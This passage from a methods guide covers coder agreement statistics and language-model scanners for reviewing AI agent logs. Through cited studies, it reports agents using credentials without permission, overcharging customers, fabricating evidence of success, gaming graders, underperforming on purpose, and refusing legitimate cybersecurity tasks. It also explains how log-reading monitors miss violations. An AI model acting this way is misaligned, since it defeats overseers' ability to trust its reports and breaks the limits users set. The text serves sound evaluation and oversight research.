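| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.08% | 98.02% |
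| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 0% |

Raw agreement is useless for distinguishing the two results, because nearly all of it comes from segments with nothing to flag. Kappa does distinguish them, as does positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both coders.

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, a paradox that Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described in 1990. Suppose each of two coders catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other segments, with independent errors. If half of the segments show the behaviour, their kappa is 0.63. If 1% do, it is 0.22, although the coders' error rates are the same. Kappas for a common code and a rare one therefore can't be compared directly.

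Some statisticians respond by using an index that stays high when one code dominates, such as Gwet's AC1. This avoids the paradox, but AC1 is 0.98 for both columns of the table, even though the coders share half of their flags in one and none in the other. It is therefore a poor choice if the rare behaviour is what matters.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents overstep their task, for example by installing software that nobody asked for. Language models acted as judges for four of the codes. To check the judges, three people labelled 200 runs, and each judge was compared with the majority label. Each cell below gives the raw agreement between a judge and the human majority, followed by kappa.

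| Code | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the wrong files | 96.5%; 0.85 | 85.0%; 0.08 | 85.0%; −0.01 |
| Fails the instruction | 72.0%; 0.37 | 68.5%; −0.12 | 70.5%; −0.03 |
| Damages the environment | 92.5%; −0.01 | 98.0%; −0.01 | 74.0%; −0.01 |
| Exhausts resources | 93.5%; −0.02 | 98.0%; −0.01 | 48.0%; 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the scores below zero largely to the paradox, since damage to the environment and exhausted resources were rare. The paradox explains how 98% agreement can occur with a kappa of −0.01, but it doesn't show that the judges were reliable.

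Assuming that the published figures all refer to the same 200 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed from the human majority on damage to the environment in four runs, Gemini in 15 and DeepSeek in 52. The human majority probably flagged only one run, which no judge flagged, and Gemini flagged 14 others. Given that violations were rare, only this combination fits both these counts and the three kappas. A judge that never flagged anything would then have agreed with the human majority on 99.5% of runs, more than any of the three judges did.

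One human-flagged run is far too few to show whether a judge can find real violations. But humans confirmed none of the 14 flags, which suggests that false alarms may be a problem. Because Gemini was the judge for the study's main results, people need to check separately the finding that one agent damaged its environment in 53% of the system tasks.

Rarity explains even less about DeepSeek's labels for exhausted resources, where raw agreement was only 48%. By the same arithmetic, the human majority flagged three runs and DeepSeek flagged 105. Part of the gap may exist because the human annotators had a rule to count ambiguous cases as no violation, while the judges' prompt had no such rule. Do and colleagues also found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, and they suspect that the judges lost track of cumulative resource use. If so, the problem would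 be worse in runs that last for days.

For rare behaviour, an analyst should publish all four counts (segments flagged by both coders, only the first, only the second, or neither) so that readers can calculate any index. The analyst should also report positive agreement and kappa, with a confidence interval. In the first column of the earlier table, the approximate 95% interval for kappa is 0.27 to 0.71, even if all 1,000 segments are independent.

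When measuring agreement, the number of positive cases matters more than the total number of segments. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of segments, it takes about 5,000 random segments to find 50 cases. Coders can label fewer segments if the sample includes extra ones that are likely to contain the behaviour, mixed with random ones so that coders can't assume every segment is a case. This provides enough cases to test the definition, but the resulting kappa applies only to the enriched sample and will usually be higher than in ordinary logs.

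### Where a segment begins and ends

The formulas above assume that the coders label the same segments. That holds for turns and whole runs, which the log format fixes, but not for episodes, which coders have to find before they can label them.

In the backup run from the previous section, an agent repeated a failed upload from turn 3 to turn 42. If it had checked the date at turn 21, one coder might mark a single episode of 40 turns, while another might decide that the check ended the first episode and mark two, covering turns 3 to 20 and turns 22 to 42. They would agree on 44 of the run's 45 turns, disagreeing only about turn 21, but one would count twice as many episodes as the other.

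One way to measure this is to match episodes by overlap. The analyst divides the number of turns that two marked episodes share by the number of turns that either covers, and accepts a match above some threshold, often 0.5. The second coder's longer episode counts as a match because its overlap with the first coder's is 21/40, or 0.53, but the shorter one does not, at 18/40, or 0.45. Agreement on boundaries is twice the number of matches divided by the two coders' total number of episodes, which gives 2/3 here. The threshold is arbitrary, so it is worth trying several. Krippendorff also developed versions of alpha for material that coders must divide up themselves.

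Coders can disagree about the boundaries of a passage as well as its label, so reporting only label agreement makes a method look better than it is. Gao and colleagues had three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) apply their Act-ONOMY vocabulary to ten runs. Each model picked out spans of text that indicated some behaviour, then labelled them. All three marked 523 of the same spans and gave 330 of those (63%) the same action and sub-action.

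The 63% measures how consistently the models labelled behaviour that all of them had noticed. It excludes spans that only one or two of them marked. If the models had marked 900 different spans between them, for example, they would have fully agreed on 37% of them. Gao and colleagues tested the first step separately on research papers, where the models extracted descriptions of behaviour and their pairwise agreement scores were 0.67 to 0.70. So the models did not always notice the same things, even in text written for human readers, which is less messy than agent logs.

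Some codes mark a point in time instead of a stretch. Weighted kappa is common for these because it penalizes near misses less than large differences, but it can hide disagreements that matter. If the steps coders mark have a standard deviation of 15 across runs, and two coders always differ by two steps, their kappa under quadratic weights would be about 0.99. Their agreement would be good enough to show that errors tend to happen early, but not to measure a gap of one or two steps between two events. To measure such a gap, the analyst should report how often the coders chose exactly the same step and how often they were within one step of each other.

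### Turns of one run are not independent

A thousand turns from 20 runs contain much less information about agreement than a thousand turns from a thousand runs, because many turns in the same run can share one cause. In the backup run, for example, a single difference of opinion between two coders could produce forty disagreements, one for each retry.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect,

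1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of turns per run and ρ is the correlation between turns of the same run. With 50 turns per run and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. The 1,000 turns are then worth about 93 independent ones, and the confidence interval becomes 3.3 times as wide. An interval of 0.27 to 0.71 would widen to include almost everything from no agreement to perfect agreement.

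The usual remedy is to resample whole runs, which is called the cluster bootstrap. From 20 runs, the analyst draws 20 at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps every turn of each run drawn, calculates kappa, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the kappa values forms the confidence interval.

Gao and colleagues used this method for a difference between rates instead of a kappa. In 32 runs with 2,289 labels, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in the last three turns of failed runs and 2.8% in the last three turns of successful ones. They resampled whole runs 10,000 times and got a 95% interval of 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points for the difference. The interval is wide because there were only 32 runs, even though they contained many labels.

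Runs can be dependent too. If 21 agents attempt the same task, a badly written instruction may confuse the coders in all 21 runs, so the analyst should resample tasks rather than individual runs. With fewer than about 20 runs or tasks, the bootstrap becomes unreliable. If there is only one run, the analyst can resample long stretches of it, but the resulting interval describes agreement on that run alone, even if it lasted a week.

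### Agreement between people, between models, and between the two

The meaning of an agreement figure depends on who the coders were. If two people agree, the codebook is clear enough for people to apply consistently. Agreement between a person and a model suggests that the model can stand in for the person. If two models agree, the labels don't depend much on the choice of model, but both may be making the same mistake.

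The tests of Act-ONOMY cover all three kinds of agreement. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the comparisons that involve people and Fleiss' kappa for agreement among the three models.

| Coders | Material | Actions | Sub-actions | Leaf categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 90 quotations | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| A person and each of three models | 36 quotations | 0.66–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.27–0.33 |
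| Three models | 523 spans | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For the ten broad actions, agreement is similar between the two people, between models, and between models and people. For the 120 leaf categories, the models agreed with one another far more than the two people did, and far more than any model agreed with a person. The samples differ, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the first two rows show that people do not reliably share the models' reading of the leaf categories. The agreement between models in the last row is therefore not enough evidence that these categories are nearly ready for use.

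Models may agree with one another partly because they learn from much of the same text and, in this case, could consult the same library of difficult examples and rules. Gao and colleagues also checked whether agreement depended on which model had produced the log. On ten runs by an older model, GPT-4o, the three judges agreed slightly better, with kappas of 0.84, 0.76 and 0.68. This is evidence against one possible bias, but it doesn't show that the judges label logs as people would.

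Human agreement also gives a standard for judging a model. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.44, a model with a kappa of 0.60 against one of them isn't necessarily a poor coder. But it may match that person's habits, so it should be compared with several people. A majority vote of three people can still hide disagreement, because it yields a label even when they split two to one on every difficult case. Studies that use a majority vote should also publish how well the people agreed before voting.

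### When both coders start from the same draft

People can also agree because a model has influenced both of them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps. Each of the 1,184 failed runs was labelled with when the decisive error happened, what caused it, when the first sign of trouble appeared, and when recovery became impossible. Labelling everything by hand would have been too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed each complete run separately and settled every label. Their kappas ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, with 0.83 for the cause of the error and weighted kappas of at least 0.94 for the three points in time.

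This is an unusually large amount of double coding, and the scores are high. But the two people worked from the same draft, so the scores don't measure how well they would have agreed without it. When both are unsure which of two plausible causes is right, each has a reason to keep the one in the draft.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect could be. If two people working from scratch agreed on the cause in 60% of runs, kappa would be 0.51, because the published shares of the study's nine categories of cause imply chance agreement of about 19%. If both people instead accepted the draft in 70% of runs and worked from scratch in the rest, again agreeing on 60% of those, overall agreement would rise to 88% and kappa to 0.85, although the definitions would be no clearer. The study doesn't show that this happened, but its kappa of 0.83 doesn't rule it out.

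The draft may still have made the final labels more accurate, even though it makes agreement between the people weaker evidence about the codebook. In a run of 40 steps, a person can easily overlook an error that a model flags, and the evidence in the draft makes the claim quick to check.

Some findings depend on this more than others. In failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7, and small disagreements would hardly change that. But the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step. If the draft placed the two events too close together and both people kept that placement, the gap would be wrong and the kappa would still be high. The study also uses these labels to test a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the two Claude models tend to misread logs in the same way, and the human reviewers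 missed those errors, the shared mistakes would be counted as successes.

Testing whether draft labels influence reviewers wouldn't take much extra work. Two people could label a random 100 runs without seeing any draft, and the analyst could compare their kappa with that of the people who saw one. The analyst could also plant wrong labels in some drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. At the very least, a study should report how often each reviewer changed the draft. If reviewers changed 2% of the labels, either the model was very good or the review was very light, and only a test like the two above can show which.

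### A code on which the judges disagreed

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 agents tried to reach their destinations and 100 others tried to talk them into routes past billboards. Three language models from different developers then scored runs on a scale of 1 to 5 for two codes, goal directedness (how logical and efficient the agent's steps towards its destination were) and manipulation susceptibility (how the agent dealt with attempts to distract it).

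On 200 runs that all three judges had scored, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65 for goal directedness and 0.20 for manipulation susceptibility. Weighted kappas between pairs of judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 for goal directedness and from 0.13 to 0.30 for manipulation susceptibility. The judges scored the same runs on the same scale for both codes, so general carelessness can't explain the difference.

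Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell a harmless detour from a successful manipulation by reading the log. This is plausible, because judges must decide why the agent changed course. The wording may also have made the code harder to apply, since it is called "susceptibility" but its published description is about how far the agent resists distraction. A judge who goes by the name would give a gullible agent a 5, while one who goes by the description would give it a 1.

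They treat goal directedness as a fairly stable measure and susceptibility to manipulation as only a soft indication, and they use neither as ground truth. This is a sensible way to handle a weak code, although even 0.65 falls just short of Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Analysts can also use low agreement to revise a codebook. Here, the analyst could fix the direction of the scale and split the code into parts that the simulation already records, such as whether another agent recommended a billboard, whether the agent followed the advice on its next move, and whether it ever reached a billboard.

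Coders often agree less on codes that require a judgement of degree. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) examined defects in the written instructions for a team of agents rather than in logs. A check on 18 of the defects gave a kappa of 0.80 for type and 0.46 for severity. Eighteen cases are too few for precise figures, but the difference is plausible, since raters might agree that a reference is out of date and still disagree about how much harm it does.

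### The objection from interpretive research

Braun and Clarke reject agreement scores for reflexive thematic analysis, their version of the method. An analyst interprets data using knowledge and experience that another reader may lack. Two people may produce the same codes simply because they had the same training. Requiring agreement can also make the analysis shallower, because the easiest way to raise kappa is to drop the codes that take thought.

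The last point applies to agent logs. The code "reached a billboard" will have a much higher kappa than "was manipulated", but an agent can reach a billboard by accident, or see through the manipulation and go there anyway. An analyst who keeps only the first code will have reliable counts of billboard visits but won't know how often agents were manipulated. One expert reading the logs closely could learn more about how the persuasion worked, and that reading could still be useful even if agreement with a second reader was low.

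Whether agreement between coders matters depends on what the analyst claims. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs. Someone might use that figure to choose between two agents or to decide whether one is safe to deploy, but it is only useful for this if other people using the same codebook would get roughly the same number. If a second team would get 10%, the 26% reflects the first team's judgement as much as the agents' behaviour, even if the first team calls its coding interpretive.

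The reply is convincing for counts, but some interpretive work doesn't produce any. An analyst who reads three logs closely and proposes that agents fabricate results after they run out of ideas doesn't need to report a kappa. Readers need the relevant passages, the reasoning and the cases that don't fit, so that they can judge the interpretation. But if the analyst goes on to say how often this happens, the code needs a definition that other coders can apply and a test of whether they apply it consistently.

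## Searching and labelling logs with language models

A codebook that is clear enough for people to apply consistently must still be applied to thousands of logs. Scanners that use language models now do much of this work.

Analysts use scanners to search for incidents and to measure how often something happens. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for coding agents that delete a database. Such deletions are rare, so people can check every flag by hand, and the scanner should miss as few as possible even if it raises many false alarms. If the analyst wants to know what share of runs contain refusals, false alarms and misses both distort the estimate.

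Dubois and colleagues describe seven steps: define the purpose, prepare a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop the scanner, validate it, and use the results. Refining the question means turning it into something observable. For example, "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Did it fail because tools were missing?" The signal would then be an error message such as "command not found".

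### Inside a scanner

Suppose an analyst wants to find every run in which an agent used a key without permission, as in the backup run. One run lasted days, and its log contains three million tokens of distinct text. Near the start, the user told the agent to use only the key in the project folder. About two million tokens later, the agent used a colleague's key to upload a file.

The scanner first selects which messages to send to the judge. Leaving out irrelevant ones saves money and helps the judge, because language models tend to miss things in the middle of a long input. But the analyst can easily leave out something essential. Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for building scanners, removes system messages by default, according to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*. These messages usually contain the agent's standing instructions. If the rule about keys were in one of them, the judge would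 not receive it. Tool results are the largest part of many logs and so the most tempting to cut, but without them the judge could not determine where the key came from.

The scanner then splits the log into chunks that fit the judge's context window. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, Scout limits each chunk to 80% of the window, so a judge that accepts a million tokens would need four chunks for this log. Scout gives the judge each chunk separately, with the same question. The first chunk contains the rule, and the third contains an upload that looks ordinary on its own. The judge could read all four chunks correctly and still miss the violation, because no chunk contains both the rule and the upload.

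One way to help a judge connect events in different chunks is to repeat the user's rules in the prompt for every chunk. Another is to have the judge list the rules and keys it finds in each chunk, then give all the lists to a further model call, which works only if the lists include the relevant facts. Transect and similar methods, which reconstruct a whole run, can also connect distant events. Events in different sub-agents' conversations are hard to connect too, because Scout scans each conversation separately and doesn't combine the results.

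The judge may also need context that isn't in the log. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, used language models to look for cheating. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the judges had difficulty telling from the log whether the agent had solved the task, so CAISI gave them the score too. The judges also flagged legitimate solutions to cybersecurity tasks as cheating, but became much more reliable when given descriptions of the intended solutions.

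Dubois and colleagues recommend that the rubric the judge applies define every category, give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it, and allow "other" as an answer. They also advise putting every rule that affects the label in the rubric instead of the surrounding prompt. Otherwise the judge and the human labellers who check it may work from different definitions.

A judge sometimes starts doing the agent's task instead of applying the rubric, for instance by trying to solve the cybersecurity challenge in the log. The usual remedy is to mark clearly where the log begins and ends and to state that the job is to grade it. Scout's standard prompt also puts the question after the log. Sometimes a judge refuses to analyse the log. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout retries up to three times when a provider's content filter blocks the reply. Refusals that persist are likely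 to be concentrated in logs about dangerous subjects, which may be the ones the analyst most needs to check.

The scanner should require the judge to explain its label and cite the relevant passage. Scout numbers the messages, prompts the judge to cite those numbers, and turns the citations into links. Dubois and colleagues recommend this because judges sometimes report content that is clearly not in the log. They also suggest asking for the explanation before the label, although this helps less with models that already reason before answering. A person still has to check that the cited passage supports the label, because a judge could cite a real upload as evidence of a stolen key when the key was the agent's own.

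The judge's answer then has to be in a form a program can store. A short example of a hand-written scanner in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* shows how this can go wrong. The program records "no" unless the first word of the judge's reply is "yes". It therefore records "no" if the judge puts its "Yes" in bold, because the reply then starts with asterisks, or if the judge says it can't analyse the log. Analysts should store failed readings separately, because otherwise these logs will look like clean runs. Scout's ready-made scanner for structured answers avoids much of this by checking the answer's format and asking the judge again if the format is wrong.

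Finally, the scanner combines the answers from the chunks. Scout's default rule depends on the type of answer, and every rule can mislead.

| Type of answer | Default rule | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Yes" if any chunk gets a "yes" | False alarms accumulate in long logs |
| Number | Average over chunks | Tool errors of 3, 5 and 4 give 4 instead of 12 |
| One label | Most common label | A refusal confined to one of four chunks disappears |
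| Several labels | Every label found in any chunk | One mistaken label stays in the result |
| Free text | A further model call combines the texts | Details missing from the texts are lost |
| Structured record | Value from the last chunk | Events in earlier chunks can disappear |

Flagging a run whenever any of its chunks is flagged produces more false positives in long runs than in short ones. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of chunks, and its errors are independent, the scanner will wrongly flag about 8% of runs with four chunks and 33% of runs with twenty. An analyst comparing agents whose runs differ in length could mistake this for a difference in behaviour.

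### Choosing the form of the answer

The simplest scanner searches for fixed text and uses no language model. This works well for program messages such as "command not found", which are worded the same way each time. It works less well for what agents write, because they can phrase the same thing in many ways. When a language model labels the logs, the analyst has to choose what kind of answer the model gives.

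| Method | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | Standard error messages, known phrases | Misses other wording; matches words used in another sense |
| Yes-or-no question | Whether something occurs | Treats mild and severe cases alike |
| One of several labels | Types or degrees of a behaviour | Boundaries between labels need careful rules |
| Count | How often something occurs | Judges lose track in long logs |
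| Comparison of two logs | Which log shows more of a quality | Gives a ranking but no rate |

Dubois and colleagues say, based on evidence they call anecdotal, that models may be more reliable at answering yes-or-no questions than at counting. An analyst who needs a count can ask the judge to list each instance with its message number and use a program to count the list. The list also makes duplicates easy to remove. When judges score on a numerical scale, they sometimes give mostly the same few values, such as the two extremes.

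Comparing two logs can help when a quality is hard to define in absolute terms, such as how clear an agent's report is. But judges can be influenced by which log comes first, and Dubois and colleagues consider this bias difficult to control. The number of pairs also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 1,000 logs would take 499,500 comparisons, or twice that if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Comparisons also only rank logs relative to each other, so the log that ranks first may be bad.

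A pattern search or a broad question can save money by selecting which logs go to a more careful judge, but the judge never receives cases that this first step misses. CAISI therefore started with criteria that were deliberately too broad, such as flagging any internet search, and then removed the false alarms.

### A refusal scanner and its score of 0.998

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their seven steps with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Their agents attempted each task ten times and performed worse than expected. When the team read some of the low-scoring logs, they found agents that refused important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through.

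Their first scanner searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few cases, but the agents worded their refusals differently, especially across model generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The search could also produce false alarms, since an agent that calls a command dangerous and makes a backup first is not refusing.

The team then gave a language model four categories for classifying the logs. Two were the critical and partial refusals described earlier, which differ in whether the agent makes meaningful progress. The others were *indirect refusal*, where the agent avoids the task without saying that it refuses, and *no refusal*, where it makes a sincere attempt. The team had the model read each log to the end, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. They tried this on ten logs and then on ten more. The model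 sometimes continued the cybersecurity task instead of classifying the log, so they clarified its role in the prompt.

Since March 2026, Scout has automatically split long logs into chunks (Meridian Labs, 2026). When a scanner returns a structured record, as the refusal scanner does, Scout by default keeps only the last chunk's result. A log split this way could therefore be labelled "no refusal" instead of "partial refusal" if the agent refused early and then worked on the task. Anyone who reuses the scanner on long runs should choose a different rule for combining results.

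To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 samples, and the team compared the scanner's answers with these labels. For the question of whether there was any refusal, the F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of refusals found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The scanner also chose the right one of the four labels in 99.0% of cases.

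The score is nearly perfect, but it is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the scanner would work elsewhere. If F1 has its usual meaning here, 0.998 on 400 samples means that the scanner made one error and correctly found at least 200 refusals. At least half of the samples were therefore refusals, either because refusals were common in these logs or because the team chose extra examples. If the error was one false alarm among 200 samples without a refusal, the false-alarm rate was 0.5%, but a sample of this size is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.8%. At those rates, 1,000 ordinary runs of which 20 contained a refusal would produce 5 to 27 false alarms alongside the 20 real cases.

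One researcher on the project produced the labels. Dubois and colleagues justify using a single labeller by calling refusal "relatively objective". That is reasonable when an agent says "I won't do this", but "meaningful progress" and "avoiding the task" require more judgement, and a second labeller could have tested whether the definitions were clear. The guide recommends that labellers not see the scanner's answers or know what the researcher expects, but they don't say in the example whether this labeller had seen the answers.

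The team also saw in the results that some agents gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or the environment was broken, so they added such cases to the rubric's definition of indirect refusal. They then rechecked the scanner on the same set. If the 0.998 comes from the first check, as the order of the text suggests, it measures the scanner under the old rubric, and the guide gives no score for the new one. If it comes from the second, the team measured it on the same cases that had led them to change the definition.

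If the first reading is right, the researcher and the scanner must have agreed on nearly all the abandoned tasks too, because they disagreed about only one sample on the main question and about four in total. The score was close to perfect even though the team was about to decide that the definition was incomplete. The new definition works only if the tasks are solvable. On a benchmark with broken tasks, an agent that correctly reports that a task is impossible would count as refusing.

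The example also has smaller inconsistencies. The text names GPT-5 as the scanner model but attributes the score to Claude Sonnet 4, although the guide says a scanner needs new validation whenever the model changes. The team says it validated 25% of its dataset, but a quarter of the 1,247 logs in its database would be 312, not 400. The example is still a good demonstration of how to develop a scanner, but a convincing error rate would require the final rubric, one named model and new logs labelled by at least two people.

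### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent comes from Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI systems. In an early demonstration on the cybersecurity benchmark InterCode, Docent found missing packages, and adding them raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. It also flagged a run in which GPT-4o failed repeatedly and then produced nonsense about "chestnut facts".

In Docent's original workflow, the user describes a behaviour in a rubric and a language model searches each log for it. The user might start with "cases of cheating", read the results, and then refine the rubric into a detailed decision procedure. Docent can also group similar results. Users can query scores, models and other stored data with DQL, a structured query language. DQL calculates results such as the average score by model without a language model, so the same query gives the same result every time.

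Transluce used to recommend search and grouping as the main workflow. It now recommends that the user ask a coding agent to write an *analysis plan*, a Python program made of queries and "readings". A query selects runs and puts them in a table, and a reading makes one model call for each row. A further query can gather the answers into a single row, so that one last call can compare them all. Docent stores the results, so a user who adds a step doesn't have to pay for the earlier ones again.

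Plans let an analyst ask more complicated questions. For instance, an analyst can select the tasks on which a new model does worse than an old one, then compare a failed run with a successful one. But mistakes can be harder to notice. If the coding agent writes a query that leaves out runs that hit a time limit, the conclusion may be wrong even if every later reading is accurate. The final call can also only use what the earlier readings recorded.

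Users can require Docent to wait for their approval before each reading. Transluce also allows automatic approval, and the coding agent can choose this setting for a particular plan. Approval helps only if the user checks the query and the prompt. The user also has to decide what counts as the behaviour, label some runs as a standard, and follow the citations back to the logs.

Meridian Labs and UK AISI developed Inspect Scout, which lets users write scanners as short programs. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to unavailable tools. Scout can also read logs from other systems, including the coding agent Claude Code. According to METR's *Running Scout Scans*, METR runs Scout scanners across its own evaluations to find agents that game the score, agents that deliberately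 underperform, and broken environments.

A scanner can run during an evaluation or afterwards. UK AISI's *Scanners* explains that Scout normally stores the findings separately from the evaluation log, so an analyst can apply a new scanner to old runs and review many evaluations together. The judge can be a different model from the one under evaluation, which may help because models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

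With Scout, the analyst explicitly chooses which messages to include, how to treat sub-agents, and how to combine chunks. The analyst also has to supply the human labels that Scout checks a scanner against. If some logs cause errors, the analyst can retry them or finish the scan without them. Finishing without them is risky if the longest or strangest logs are the ones that fail.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

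In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used Docent to analyse 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks, with GPT-5 at medium reasoning as the judge. For each benchmark they wrote six rubrics, covering violated instructions, tool failures, environment problems, self-correction, verification and shortcuts.

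The most consequential discovery from Docent's analysis was that some of the example tasks in the τ-bench agent's prompt came from the test set. The team had taken this agent from the official τ-bench repository. They excluded its runs, which had cost $1,000, from their results, leaving 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for the statistical comparisons.

Individual logs contained other behaviour that would not be visible in a score. Some agents that were supposed to reproduce scientific papers wrote invented values into the papers' code. In eight cases, agents doing web research came across the benchmark's answers online, though they didn't always use them. In the excluded τ-bench runs, one agent charged a customer $2,010 when the budget was $1,000, and others used the wrong credit card.

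The comparisons of successful and failed runs are harder to interpret. The table gives the share of runs that the judge flagged on AssistantBench, which tests web research, and CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published computations.

| Benchmark and code | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench: broken instruction | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| AssistantBench: environment problem | 56.4% | 2.3% |
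| CORE-Bench: broken instruction | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| CORE-Bench: environment problem | 40.3% | 10.6% |

The largest difference, a 24-fold ratio between the two groups for environment problems on AssistantBench, is mostly a result of how the rubric defined those problems. One condition for a flag was that the agent had given no final answer, and a run without an answer is very unlikely to succeed. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much a crashing browser reduces the chance of success.

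The verification findings have a milder version of the same problem. Agents that checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure comes from SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks. Its rubric counted a check only if the agent wrote a test and its solution passed that test, so the verification flag partly measured the quality of the solution.

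Kapoor and colleagues' table shows that agents break explicit instructions more often in failed runs, but it doesn't establish their claim that this is often why the runs fail. On AssistantBench, agents also broke instructions in nearly half of the successful runs. The team acknowledges that establishing the cause would require correcting the error at the point of failure and rerunning the agent from there.

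People checked a sample of the judge's flags for three of the 24 rubrics.

| Benchmark and rubric | Flags checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench: broken instruction | 49 | 0.87 |
| CORE-Bench: verification | 31 | 1.00 |
| τ-bench: broken instruction | 36 | 0.94 |

These are good results, although a true precision of about 0.89 could still produce 31 correct flags out of 31. But one of the three checks was on a benchmark that the team excluded from the comparisons, and the team reports no results for SciCode, although it says it checked that benchmark too. For one AssistantBench rubric, the team also compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and found a kappa of 0.82.

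The team did not measure recall, because looking for missed cases would have meant reading long logs that the judge had not flagged. This gap hardly affects the findings about the leaked test data or the $2,010 charge, which anyone can confirm in the published logs, but it makes the comparisons between failed and successful runs less certain. If the judge missed more violations in failed runs, perhaps because those logs were longer, the true difference would be larger than the table shows, and it would be smaller if the judge missed more in successful runs.

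### CAISI's search for cheating

CAISI, part of NIST, searched its past evaluations for agents that had solved tasks in ways the evaluators did not intend. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, so that the result no longer measures the intended skill. The definition depends on the evaluator's intention, and NIST states that the model's intention doesn't matter for this purpose. This makes the code easier to apply, because the judge doesn't have to decide whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong.

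CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a scanner that gave three language models the log, the score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples for that benchmark. Each model cited messages, justified its labels and gave a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also remove a real case that only one model noticed. For example, ratings of 10, 1 and 1 average 4, which is below the threshold.

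CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent accesses information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task, for instance by disabling a check or crashing a server instead of exploiting the specified weakness.

| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating, at least |
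|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds on the share of all logs, including those of failed runs. The effect on a benchmark's score can be proportionally larger. If agents solved 20% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, for example, 4.8% of all logs would amount to 24% of the successes.

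The figures don't show how often agents knowingly broke rules. CAISI had not told the agents on Cybench that they couldn't look up answers online. Its rules for CVE-Bench did forbid looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable for agents to download and inspect the source code. After the review, CAISI rewrote the instructions, took its coding evaluations offline and limited internet access in its cybersecurity evaluations. The clearer instructions also reduced the scanner's false alarms, because the judges could now compare the agent's actions with explicit rules.

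## Letting language models find the categories

A scanner can miss behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a command from a coding run in which the agent had searched the project's history for the official fix. The model labelled this "a routine investigation step", and flagged the problem only when the prompt described this way of cheating. This is only one case, but it shows why an analyst may want to derive categories from the logs.

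Deriving categories by hand takes a lot of reading, so researchers have started to automate it. One approach groups log summaries by similarity and has a language model name each group. The other has a model read the findings and propose the categories directly.

### Grouping summaries by similarity

A well-known example is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic uses to study how people use its Claude models. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. Finally, a language model reads samples from each cluster, gives it a title and description, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Processing 100,000 conversations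 cost about $49.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for topics, but it is much weaker evidence that Clio can identify anything rare, or behaviour in agent logs, which is often harder to identify than a topic.

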